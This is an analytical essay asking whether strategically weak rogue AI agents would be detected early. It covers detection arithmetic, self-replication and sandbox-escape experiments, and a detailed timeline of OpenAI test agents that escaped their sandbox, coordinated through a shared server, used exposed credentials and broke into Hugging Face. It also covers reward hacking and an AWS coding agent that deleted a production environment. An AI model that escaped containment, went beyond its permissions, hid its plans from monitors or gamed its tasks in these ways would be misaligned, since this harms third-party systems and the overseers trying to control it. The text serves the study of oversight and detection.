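# Would strategically weak rogue AI agents be caught early?

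## What is a strategically weak rogue agent, and what counts as catching it early?

A rogue AI agent is one that acts outside what its developer or operator permits, whatever its motive. Some agents are strategically weak, meaning they are very good at writing code and breaking into computers but poor at planning, keeping secrets and judging how people will react. Companies and governments have a practical reason to care whether people would notice, trace and remove a rogue agent of this kind before it did serious harm. One reason is that a failed attempt may act as a warning shot, a limited incident that reveals a danger before a far worse incident occurs.

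An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model receives a goal and proposes a step. A surrounding program carries out the step, such as running a command or opening a web page, and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next step. The Week's *Are rogue AI agents the next catastrophic threat* (2026) lists three things that an agent has and a chatbot lacks: a goal, a set of tools and permission to act on its own. In its example, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Delhi, and the agent searches the sites, compares prices, fills in the card details and books the flight without the user approving any of the steps in between.

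The model is only one part of this machinery. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, describes a stack that also includes the hardware, the program that splits the goal into smaller tasks, a memory that carries notes from one session to the next, and the connections to outside services. These parts can sit on different machines with different owners. An agent could therefore move to a new computer without the model if it could still send requests to the company that hosts the model.

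### What makes an agent rogue

When a criminal uses an agent to attack a bank, the agent is doing what its user asks, and the culprit is human. That is a different problem from an agent doing something nobody directed it to do, and Bollinger and colleagues exclude the criminal's case from their study. Researchers use the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The evaluation group METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

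An agent can go rogue for much more ordinary reasons than the popular picture suggests, in which it seeks power by copying itself, gathering money and computing, and resisting shutdown. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) cites an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and kept hitting targets that regenerate instead of finishing the race. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing the task. This is harmless in a game, but an agent with network access may find that the quickest way to a high score is to break into somebody else's computer. In July 2026 a pre-release OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from other systems, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported, and OpenAI agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without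 authorisation.

An agent can also go rogue without cheating. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at the cloud company AWS that received a routine bug-fix task in December 2025. It deleted and rebuilt the production environment, and the service went down for 13 hours. Nobody had asked the agent to do this, but it evidently had the access rights. Access rights only roughly match what the people in charge would permit, so an agent can go rogue by doing something its access rights allow but those people would not.

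In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, Moody (2026) objects to the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides the real issues. The objection is fair against stories of machine rebellion, but has less force against a definition that refers only to what an agent did and what its operator allowed. Motive still matters once people try to stop the agent. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates accidental loss of control, which ends when someone breaks the faulty connection between systems, from adversarial loss of control, in which the system adapts to each countermeasure. An agent that strayed from its task while fixing a bug is unlikely to resist being removed from the server.

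### Technical skill and strategic skill

Technical skill is the ability to do tasks with checkable results, such as writing code or exploiting software flaws. Strategic skill is the ability to plan over long periods, keep secrets, choose when to act and foresee how others will respond.

Imagine an agent that has to analyse a database and finds its access blocked. It discovers an unreported flaw in the access software, writes a working exploit and gets in. Few human engineers could do that in an afternoon. But at every step the agent writes its plan, in plain English, to a log that the security staff read each morning. An agent with the same technical skill and more strategic skill might have kept the plan out of the log, or worked out that the database was not worth the risk of discovery.

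In real cases, strategic skill comes in degrees, and an agent may be good at one part of it and very poor at another. Moody recounts how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks. Some of their edits came from an account whose name looked identical to an administrator's, with a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. This was a fairly clever disguise, but the agents used it on a wiki, a kind of site that normally keeps a history of every change.

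Strategic skill is also hard to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about misaligned models by claiming that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly cover the secrecy part of strategic skill. Among its limitations, it lists that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes, and that evaluation awareness, a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. These two problems compound each other, because a model that recognises a test can behave differently in it, and tests are most likely to miss the ability to hide. Calling an agent strategically weak therefore describes only what people have seen it do so far.

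### Where the agent could run, and who could see it

Every agent needs a computer, and the computer's owner is usually the person best placed to notice something odd.

Many agents run inside their developer's own systems, where staff test them and use them for research. The developer can record nearly everything there, including the text the model produces, the commands it runs, and the machines it touches. Anthropic lists safeguards including automated monitoring of past activity, reviews of proposed code changes, sandboxes, and classifiers that block some actions. People outside the company see almost none of this. A business that runs an agent in its own cloud account is in a similar position, and Bollinger and colleagues judge that arrangement almost entirely opaque from outside unless someone leaks a file or misconfigures a dashboard. The model's provider normally logs the requests as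 well, but some providers let large customers turn this logging off.

An agent could instead run on computing that it rents or takes from others. Renting need not cost much. Bollinger and colleagues estimate around $75 a day for a highly active agent. The cloud provider then has an account, a payment record and a history of use. If the agent takes the computing with stolen passwords or through a break-in, the victim could also notice. The evidence is often split between several parties, because many agents run their tools on one machine and send each step of reasoning to a model hosted elsewhere, as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code does. The model's host sees the requests, the machine's owner can see the files and commands, and a network operator can see connections to the host's known addresses. Each sees only part of the activity, and that part may look like ordinary business.

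A rogue agent could also run on hardware that nobody monitors. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, so an agent built on one needs no provider, and no provider logs its requests. The same would be true of a developer's secret model if someone, or the model itself, copied the parameters out. The machine keeps its own records, but only a person with access to it can read them. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that almost no traces are visible from outside, and say that reports from people who happen to deal with the agent over the internet may be the only external sign. The need for suitable hardware is still a real limit. A cybersecurity director told the researchers that a system at the frontier of capability needs at least eight to sixteen of the specialised processors known as GPUs, and some designs need seventy-two or more, so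 the agent would need a server room and someone to pay for its electricity.

Bollinger and colleagues built this map from published literature and expert interviews, and finished it in June 2026, a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It is probably more reliable than its sources and date suggest, because who holds which records depends mostly on how the systems are built, though holding records doesn't mean anyone reads them.

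### Detection, attribution and removal

Detection means noticing that something is wrong, attribution means finding out who or what is behind it, and removal means ending every running copy. Each can succeed while another fails, though people often group all three together as "catching" an agent.

Hospital staff who find an intruder in their network have detected it, but they may not know whether it is a criminal gang, a gang's AI tool or an agent that nobody directs. Bollinger and colleagues note that a rogue agent has a lineage, made up of the laboratory that built it, its training and the setting that gave it freedom to act. Investigators can trace this lineage early on, but it becomes harder to trace as the agent acquires its own computing. One software engineer they interviewed thought it futile to tell agents from humans by technical traces and advised defenders to treat both alike.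 That may be enough for the hospital, which mainly needs the intruder out, but it does little to protect the next victim, because a model provider cannot cut off an agent that nobody has identified.

Attribution can also come before detection. Bollinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical defence ministry that gives an AI system control over military supplies. Everyone knows which system is in charge, but nobody notices for six months that its decisions have drifted from what the commanders intend.

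Removal is the most demanding of the three. Gruetzemacher divides it into containment, which halts the incident, and neutralisation, which eliminates the threat before anyone lifts the containment. After containment but before neutralisation, a hostile system might leave dormant clones on scattered devices and start again once the emergency measures relax. The cause can also outlast the incident in more ordinary ways. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change over time, distinguishes the visible incident from its durable cause, which may be a stored item that the agent will load again in a later session. An operator who stops the program but keeps its memory may therefore leave the cause in place. Two of the systems the survey reviews, MAGE and EDDOps, together connect detection with containment, but neither repairs the further items that the agent has derived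 from the faulty item.

### Two meanings of "early"

Detection delay is the time between an agent's first unauthorised act and the moment someone able to stop it notices. An unread log entry does not end the delay. In one experiment that Bollinger and colleagues describe, an agent assigned to publish a phone app invented a telephone number instead of asking its operators for the right one, and they found out only when they analysed the logs afterwards. The start of the delay can also be unclear. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark that scores monitoring tools on when they catch a misbehaving agent as well as whether they do, depends on labels for the step at which the agent diverged. *StepShield* warns that one of its measures is sensitive to the quality of those labels.

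How short the delay must be depends on whether "early" means before the agent does serious harm or before it has copies that would outlast the first shutdown. The AWS agent left no copies, but it had done its damage by the time anyone could react. Bollinger and colleagues also imagine the opposite case, in which an agent in a laboratory spends weeks obtaining extra computing through requests that look legitimate, and copies itself to outside machines. Researchers notice the unusual computing use and isolate the agent before anyone is harmed, but several copies are already running elsewhere.

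No fixed number of hours satisfies either test. Human intruders often take weeks or months over a campaign, while Bollinger and colleagues think an agent could gather resources in hours. "Serious" has no settled threshold either. They cite a scale from the safety organisation Apollo Research whose lowest band, "deviation", covers any harm short of national-level consequences. A break-in at a single company would fall in that band, though the company would probably consider it serious.

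Five defences could bring about an early capture, and each needs something different in order to work:

- Monitoring needs a person or program that reads the agent's activity soon enough and has the power to halt it.
- Shutdown by cloud and model providers needs a provider that can tell a rogue agent from a paying customer, perhaps through a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which the provider verifies who is buying its service.
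- A honeypot, a decoy system, account or file with no legitimate use, needs the agent to touch it and someone to act on the alarm.
- Financial tracing needs the agent to pay or receive money through a channel that keeps records, and an investigator who can link those records to the machines it runs on.
- Law enforcement needs a person or company that a court can hold responsible, as in the suit against OpenAI over Hugging Face described by Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, or else legal power over the machines themselves.

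## Why might poor strategy expose an agent, and why might it not?

Poor strategy might expose an agent early because a hidden operation involves many steps, and one careless step can give it away. An agent running without permission has to find a computer, move files onto it, keep its access and obtain more computing power. A weak planner is likely to act before it is ready and to leave traces. If it has copied itself, the copies will tend to make the same mistakes, so defenders who learn to recognise one copy may be able to find the rest.

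People who doubt that poor strategy would expose an agent can accept that each attempt would be clumsy, because an agent can make many attempts and only one has to work. Defenders ignore alarms, and software works faster than people respond to it. An agent that is good enough at breaking into computers may also not need much of a plan. Nobody has measured most of the numbers that would settle the question, but simple arithmetic helps show which ones matter. The figures below are illustrative unless they come from a named experiment.

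### Exposure at every step

Suppose each step independently has the same chance p of exposing the agent. The agent's chance of getting through n steps unnoticed is then (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1%, this is 37% for 1,000 steps and below 1% for 5,000. A more careful agent with p = 0.01% has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, so small differences in the risk per step matter a lot over a long operation.

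However, p depends on the defenders as well as the agent. It is the chance that a step leaves a suspicious trace, multiplied by the chance that someone reads the trace and acts on it. The 0.1% above could come from an agent that leaves a trace in 1% of its steps and staff who follow up one trace in ten. If the staff follow up only one in a hundred, the same clumsy agent survives 1,000 steps 90% of the time, the same survival rate it would get by leaving traces a tenth as often.

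*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists the traces that a self-copying agent would leave, including large file transfers, unusual processor use and network scanning. It also points out that large model transfers are routine on machines used for AI work. Staff could easily see such a transfer without suspecting a rogue agent.

The assumption of a constant p is also doubtful. The closest real data are on agents failing at tasks, not being exposed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. On that model, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. In 2026, Ord concluded instead that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026)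 notes that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would make the risk appear to fall even if it stayed constant within each task.

Exposure could work the same way. If half of all rogue agents were on poorly watched networks, with p = 0.01%, and half were on well-watched ones, with p = 0.19%, the average would still be 0.1%, but 53% of the agents would survive 1,000 steps instead of 37%. Whatever their skill, about six in seven of the survivors would be on the poorly watched networks.

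### What agents did under threat of termination

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents' planning on a cluster of machines managed by Kubernetes, a system that starts, stops and counts copies of programs. Each agent ran as a service on the cluster, with instructions to keep that service continuously available and a warning that services might be scaled down to save resources. An automated process then began removing copies from the agent's deployment, the group of copies that Kubernetes manages together. Adding copies to the same deployment was futile because the process would remove them too. The agent had to realise this and set up a separate deployment, which the researchers counted as an escape.

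Each of the 21 models, which date from 2024 to mid-2025, went through ten trials. Versions with and without extended reasoning count as separate models. The agents launched at least one new copy in 131 of the 210 trials but escaped in only 25. Fourteen of the 21 models never escaped.

| Model | Launched a copy | Escaped | Made more copies than needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
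| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The individual failures are more informative than the rates. Qwen-2.5-72b raised its doomed deployment to nine copies, then raised it to nine again after the number fell. Qwen3-32b created a new deployment and immediately tried to create it again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped with three copies, then checked the old deployment, which was still shrinking, and created another three copies that it didn't need.

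In an easier test, where agents had to handle a surge of requests, Qwen3-8b picked the first deployment on the list instead of its own and scaled an unrelated service to ten copies. An agent based on o4-mini, instructed not to use the cluster's resources, kept checking its status until it ran out of time.

The tests support the claim that weak planners leave traces that would help defenders. Needless copies use computing that someone is paying for, and the owner of an unrelated service would probably wonder why it had suddenly grown.

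They only measure whether an agent notices that a plan has failed and changes it, though, which is one part of strategic skill. The agents had nobody to hide from and no reason to wait for a better moment, so the low escape rates are weak evidence of how well they would handle secrecy or timing. Escaping may not even have been a rogue act, since the instructions asked the agent to keep the service running.

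Some of Zhang and colleagues' more detailed conclusions have weak support. They report that, in the test with the surge of requests, a threat of shutdown made o4-mini more willing to copy itself despite a ban on using resources, but the increase was only from two trials in ten to three. They also conclude that explicit reasoning makes agents less reckless, but the appendix reverses the main text's termination results for Qwen3-32b with and without reasoning, so that comparison is unreliable.

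*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the termination results. It comes from the same laboratory and gives the same figures for the same 21 models, so it is not an independent confirmation. It also reports that, in hacking challenges, models quickly solved the simpler problems but consistently failed those that needed long-range planning. The models tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at changing course after an error.

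Results like these go out of date quickly. Air and colleagues instructed agents to break into a server and install a working copy of an open-weight model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%. That task is more technical than strategic, but it would be rash to assume that planning hasn't improved too.

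### Many attempts, one success

If each attempt has a chance s of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^k. With s = 1% and k = 300, this is about 95%. An agent that fails 99 times out of 100 can therefore still be dangerous, because 300 attempts is not many for software that can run in several copies day and night.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-driven worm that spread even though its attacks often failed. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. This one used an open-weight model small enough for a single GPU, and the researchers released it in an isolated network of 33 machines on which they had planted common security flaws. The worm gained full control in only 44% of its attempts, and two-thirds of the failures came from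 attack code that didn't work. But its copies kept returning to the difficult machines until an attack succeeded. Across 15 runs, it spread to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines over seven days.

The worm had no plan for avoiding capture because Guan and colleagues deliberately left out anything that would help it hide. Their experiment did not test whether a security team would have stopped it. The worm did have a well-designed program around the model, which checked each new plan against earlier failures, kept two copies from attacking the same machine and passed on what each copy had learned. People wrote that program, so its strategy is not the model's. But writing such a program is a coding task, so a technically skilled agent might build or find one and make up for some of its own poor judgement.

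Technical skill can also replace planning more directly. A traditional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop it by patching the flaws it uses. Guan and colleagues' worm read public security notices and exploited three flaws disclosed after its model was trained. An agent that can do this needs to prepare less, because it can deal with obstacles as it meets them.

The 95% figure overstates the agent's chances for two reasons. The first is that some targets are harder than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that repeated attempts at a single problem cut the chance of total failure exponentially, while the average over problems of unequal difficulty improves much more slowly. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same pattern from the formula above. Suppose that attempts succeed 10% of the time on one target in ten and never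 on the other nine. The average success rate is still 1%, but 300 attempts on one randomly chosen target have only about a 10% chance of success. The agent would do much better by moving on to other targets, but that requires knowing when to give up, which Qwen-2.5-72b got wrong on the cluster.

Failed attempts can also alert people. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of leading defenders to shut down the whole operation. The agent then has at most a 17% chance of succeeding before it is shut down, however many attempts it is prepared to make. If defenders merely block one account and the other copies carry on, the chance of success moves back towards 95%. Persistence therefore helps mainly where defenders detect single attempts without connecting them, so tracing attempts to the same operation matters more than it seems.

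### When copies share their mistakes

Both formulas assume independence, but copies of one model are not independent because they have the same training and often the same instructions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the failures that can result, including cases where agents built on one model all fail on the same input.

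*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how strongly agents built on the same model share errors. In simulated betting markets on 50 questions, their errors had a correlation ρ of 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By a standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Together, the ten got 67.6% of the questions right, slightly fewer than a single agent did alone. Forecasting is very different from hacking, so the figure itself probably doesn't carry over, but there is no obvious reason why copies would share errors in forecasting and not in hacking.

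When copies of an agent share the same errors, the first detection becomes less likely, but removing every copy after it becomes easier. If 100 copies each have a 10% chance of giving themselves away and their errors are independent, at least one will almost certainly do so, but it is practically impossible that all of them will. If the copies behave identically, there is a 90% chance that defenders notice none of them and a 10% chance that they can find every one. Shared errors also weaken the argument that repeated attempts make success likely. If 300 attempts each have a 1% chance of success but all succeed or fail together, the chance of any success stays at 1% instead of rising to 95%.

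Real copies would fall somewhere in between. They run on different machines, and a model's output varies from run to run. Air and colleagues found that their agents used several methods to transfer the model and set up each new copy differently, which would make it harder to find every copy by one technical signature. Defenders would do better to look for a shared habit, such as writing plans in a log.

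Defenders who rely on AI may have shared errors of their own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote software to the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. The paper argues that the problem is worse when a single model writes, defends and tests software, because the same blind spots recur at each stage. A company that monitors a rogue agent with another copy of the agent's model could have this problem.

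Using a different company's model helps, but perhaps less than hoped. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. In the forecasting study, mixing models reduced the correlation to 0.40, making ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

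These measurements call for some caution. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that estimated shared error can almost disappear when the analyst changes the definition of independence or the set of models and questions. Two models that miss the same question may share a flaw, or the question may just be hard.

### Growth during the delay

A population that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) during a detection delay of T days. Suppose an agent starts with ten copies and their number doubles every two days. Defenders would have about 12 copies to remove if they noticed after 12 hours, fewer than 60 after five days, and 320 after ten days.

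Both figures are plausible. Organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite. The worm built by Guan and colleagues spread from one machine to about 21 in a week, which implies a doubling time of about 1.6 days.

Single copies can appear much faster. Air and colleagues gave one instruction to an agent on a machine in Canada. The agent broke into a server in the United States, copied its model and instructions there, and started the new copy. That copy did the same on a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same on a server in India. The three replications took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, without human help. Across their experiments, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes.

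At one doubling per hour, the formula would give 2^240 copies after ten days, a number with 73 digits, but the agent would run out of machines long before that. Each target needs a suitable GPU, an internet connection and a flaw that the agent can exploit, and Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck. Their experiment did not test this search, because they supplied the addresses, planted easy flaws and installed no defences. A real population might grow quickly at first and then level off as the easy targets ran out.

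Growth also creates more chances of exposure. If a single copy takes 100 steps a day with p = 0.1%, it has a 37% chance of going unnoticed for ten days. A population that starts with one copy and doubles every two days takes about 9,000 steps in the same period. If the copies' errors are independent, the chance that nobody notices any copy is roughly one in 8,000. A strategically skilled agent might stay small for this reason. One that copies itself whenever it can will probably be detected sooner, though defenders will then have more copies to remove.

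Quick detection may still come too late. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a fairly simple self-copying program with no strategic skill, infected about a tenth of the computers on the internet within 24 hours. Administrators in the United States discovered it when they arrived at work, which was very fast compared with today's median detection time of ten days.

### Could an early escaped agent keep going?

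An escaped agent could also fail without anyone catching it. There is a good argument that the first agents able to run whole cyberattacks by themselves would struggle to survive on their own. They would have to earn or steal enough money and computing power to keep running, and those that couldn't would soon stop. Their goals might drift over time, because no fixed code defines them. Their original operators might regain control or trigger a built-in kill switch, which is how some earlier malware ended. Even if a population of agents did sustain itself, constant policing might keep it to a small nuisance, much as it does with cybercrime.

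This argument seems fairly convincing for the earliest systems, but it is less reassuring about harm, since an agent can do a lot of damage before its money runs out. Poor judgement might even make the damage worse. An agent that grabs whatever resources it can, with no sense of what will provoke a response, would probably fail in the end but could disrupt many other people's systems first. We also can't infer from this argument how long the early period will last. Agents might become able to sustain themselves without any clear warning, and they could become very hard to shut down soon afterwards.

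Some writers of fictional scenarios assume that weak agents will come first, and in their stories people know about these agents. In one timeline, agents begin copying themselves out of control in mid-2026 but are too dumb to be a major concern, and they change little before a far more capable system breaks out in October 2027. In another story, several weak agents leak onto the internet and remind security experts of the Morris worm. They don't come close to destroying the world, but governments rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications, and open websites start restricting access to keep bots out.

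In other writers' stories, the first agent to escape is highly capable from the start, and in two of them it gets onto the internet largely undetected. These are the writers' assumptions, not evidence about which agents will come first. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment, which fits better with the scenarios that begin with weak agents.

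## How long did the agents that attacked Hugging Face go unstopped?

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 spent about two and a half days inside its systems before its staff cut them off. Six days later, OpenAI began shutting down the test the agents came from, although in late May some of its staff had seen agents getting around their restrictions. Both companies and a team of outside researchers have published accounts, so we can check most of the dates against more than one source.

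Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. The first and last recovered actions come from Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Times are in UTC.

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 12 | An agent in training left the first note for other agents on an OpenAI server |
| May 26 | Agents got onto the internet without permission, and around this time an OpenAI team saw some of it |
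| June 26 | Agents gained administrator access to the server |
| June 27 | An alert led OpenAI's responders to the agents' message board, but the test went on |
| July 4–6 | The agents' traffic brought the server down, and OpenAI investigated and rebuilt it |
| July 8 | Agents got back onto the internet (00:06) and started a new message board |
| July 9, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later recovered |
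| July 10 | An agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 11, 16:07 | Agents ran their first command on those systems |
| July 13, 14:14 | Last recovered action, around the time Hugging Face cut off access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert |
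| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly took responsibility |

### How the agents found each other

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes with no direct internet access. It also turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do.

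Many of the tasks may have been impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task and a large computing budget can do little except look for another way to pass.

The agents got out of their sandboxes through Artifactory, a server from which they could download software packages. Many agents shared it and, unlike the sandboxes, it could reach the internet. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left the first note there, asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. OpenAI had given them a shared login, so they could do this without breaking into anything. By May 26, agents had also found a flaw that let them use the server to reach the internet, and they shared the method through their notes.

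### Why nobody stopped them in May or June

OpenAI's staff noticed the agents at least three times before the attack on Hugging Face. The first time was in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and breaking the rules by accessing the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July server failure didn't know about the board or understand its significance. The company is still reviewing why.

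The agents had already reached Hugging Face by then. On May 26, agents used other people's exposed credentials to write files to its platform and set up a relay there for reaching other websites. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this to the July attack, but its agents were using the platform without permission more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

The best chance to stop them probably came on June 27, when a monitoring tool flagged an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff then advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI's report gives no reason for this advice. One likely explanation is that the test required agents to hack, so the alarm looked like a sign that it was working.

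The third time, the agents had sent Artifactory so much traffic that it failed. On July 5, responders found that someone had created an unauthorised administrator account and installed software for running commands. They took the server offline, removed the shared login, blocked the flaw and reported it to the server's developer, JFrog. This was a reasonable response to a security hole, but the tests resumed on July 7 and agents were back on the internet just after midnight. The rebuild had wiped the message board but had not changed the model. OpenAI had trained the model while agents were using such boards, and the training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour.

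OpenAI therefore had most of the important facts by the end of June, but they were spread among different people. The leaders in charge on July 5 did not know about the message board that the June 27 responders knew about. The agents left many traces, but the chance that someone would act on any one of them was low. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals could, with hindsight, have led to an earlier response.

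OpenAI also wasn't reading much of what these agents wrote. It monitored its models' written reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding, and less in research tests like this one. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that he wasn't sure why any leading laboratory wouldn't watch its agents' logs constantly, and called doing so "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI has since extended the monitoring, and says the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents wrote down their plans so openly, but it is the company's own estimate, and its researchers had used hindsight from this incident to improve their monitors' ability to spot such behaviour.

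An alarm had already gone off on June 27, so a new rule about responding to alerts may matter more than the new monitor. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under that rule, the on-call staff would have needed a reason to let the test continue.

### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

On July 9, the agents gained a base outside OpenAI by taking over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. After finding the exposed credentials on July 10, one agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to reveal its stored secrets as it processed the file. Eleven and a half hours later, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours after that, they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. They eventually ran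 code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The damage was small compared with what this access would have allowed. According to Hugging Face's timeline, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to ExploitGym or a similar test. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 recovered actions failed, and that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud in a mode that only simulates the result. Since the agents held powerful credentials for more than a day, their restraint probably limited the damage more than quick detection did.

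Hugging Face noticed the attack by correlating several weak signals. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real warnings from everyday noise in its security data.

The disclosure doesn't give the hour when this happened, but July 11 was a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut off the agents the following Monday. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that a warning may have gone unread over the weekend, although the company doesn't say so.

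By the time Hugging Face acted on Monday, July 13, many of the attacking agents were already gone, so it faced a much weaker attack than it would have on Saturday night. At around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that an AI analysis later ranked as the most important coordinators. Nobody has publicly explained why, but the outside researchers who studied the incident think an external process killed the agents, since they hadn't been discussing any shared deadline. The remaining agents still collected database passwords and joined the company's private network, and early on July 13 they copied its source code.

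### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

The agents' base at Modal had no direct network path to Hugging Face's clusters, but Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the base while fighting the intrusion. They matched these logs with records from their own servers and recovered about 17,600 actions, which they sorted into about 6,280 groups of related activity.

The agents had split up and encrypted many of the files and commands they sent, so Hugging Face had a lot to decipher. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack code. It ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead, and says it finished in hours what would usually take days. Other victims may not have a suitable model ready or enough hardware to run one.

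One detection in 17,600 actions implies, very roughly, a risk of about 0.006% per action, which is lower than the 0.01% of the careful agent imagined earlier. This figure understates how visible the agents were to Hugging Face, because many of the actions took place on the outside base, where Hugging Face couldn't see them, and because detection came some time before the last action. But the attack shows that a noisy agent can get through thousands of steps if nobody is reading the alerts.

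Much of this evidence survived only because the agents did not delete it. An agent that expected an investigation might have erased its logs from the outside base, leaving Hugging Face to rely mostly on its own records.

### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, it attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but said it didn't know which model the system used. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

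The July 19 alert was instead about agents that had broken into OpenAI's own research computers. A monitoring tool detected unusual requests involving the identities that control access there. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test that evening. They also found an account on another company's storage service where the agents had been keeping files.

On July 20, OpenAI found credentials for Hugging Face among those files. It asked Hugging Face to replace them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two while responding to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail in the story. Hugging Face added that its own investigation had turned up OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account.

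OpenAI (2026) announced the next day that its models were responsible and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is accurate but incomplete, because the later technical report shows that the actions that triggered the alert were not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have taken much longer to identify itself as the source. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI first by following up the server's name, but it's unclear when its staff first noticed that clue.

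After Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, it took about a week to identify their source, and they kept running the whole time. Hugging Face could remove them from its own systems, but only OpenAI could shut them down. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had stopped all work involving the agents' model family, but it then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29.

### What the outside investigators found

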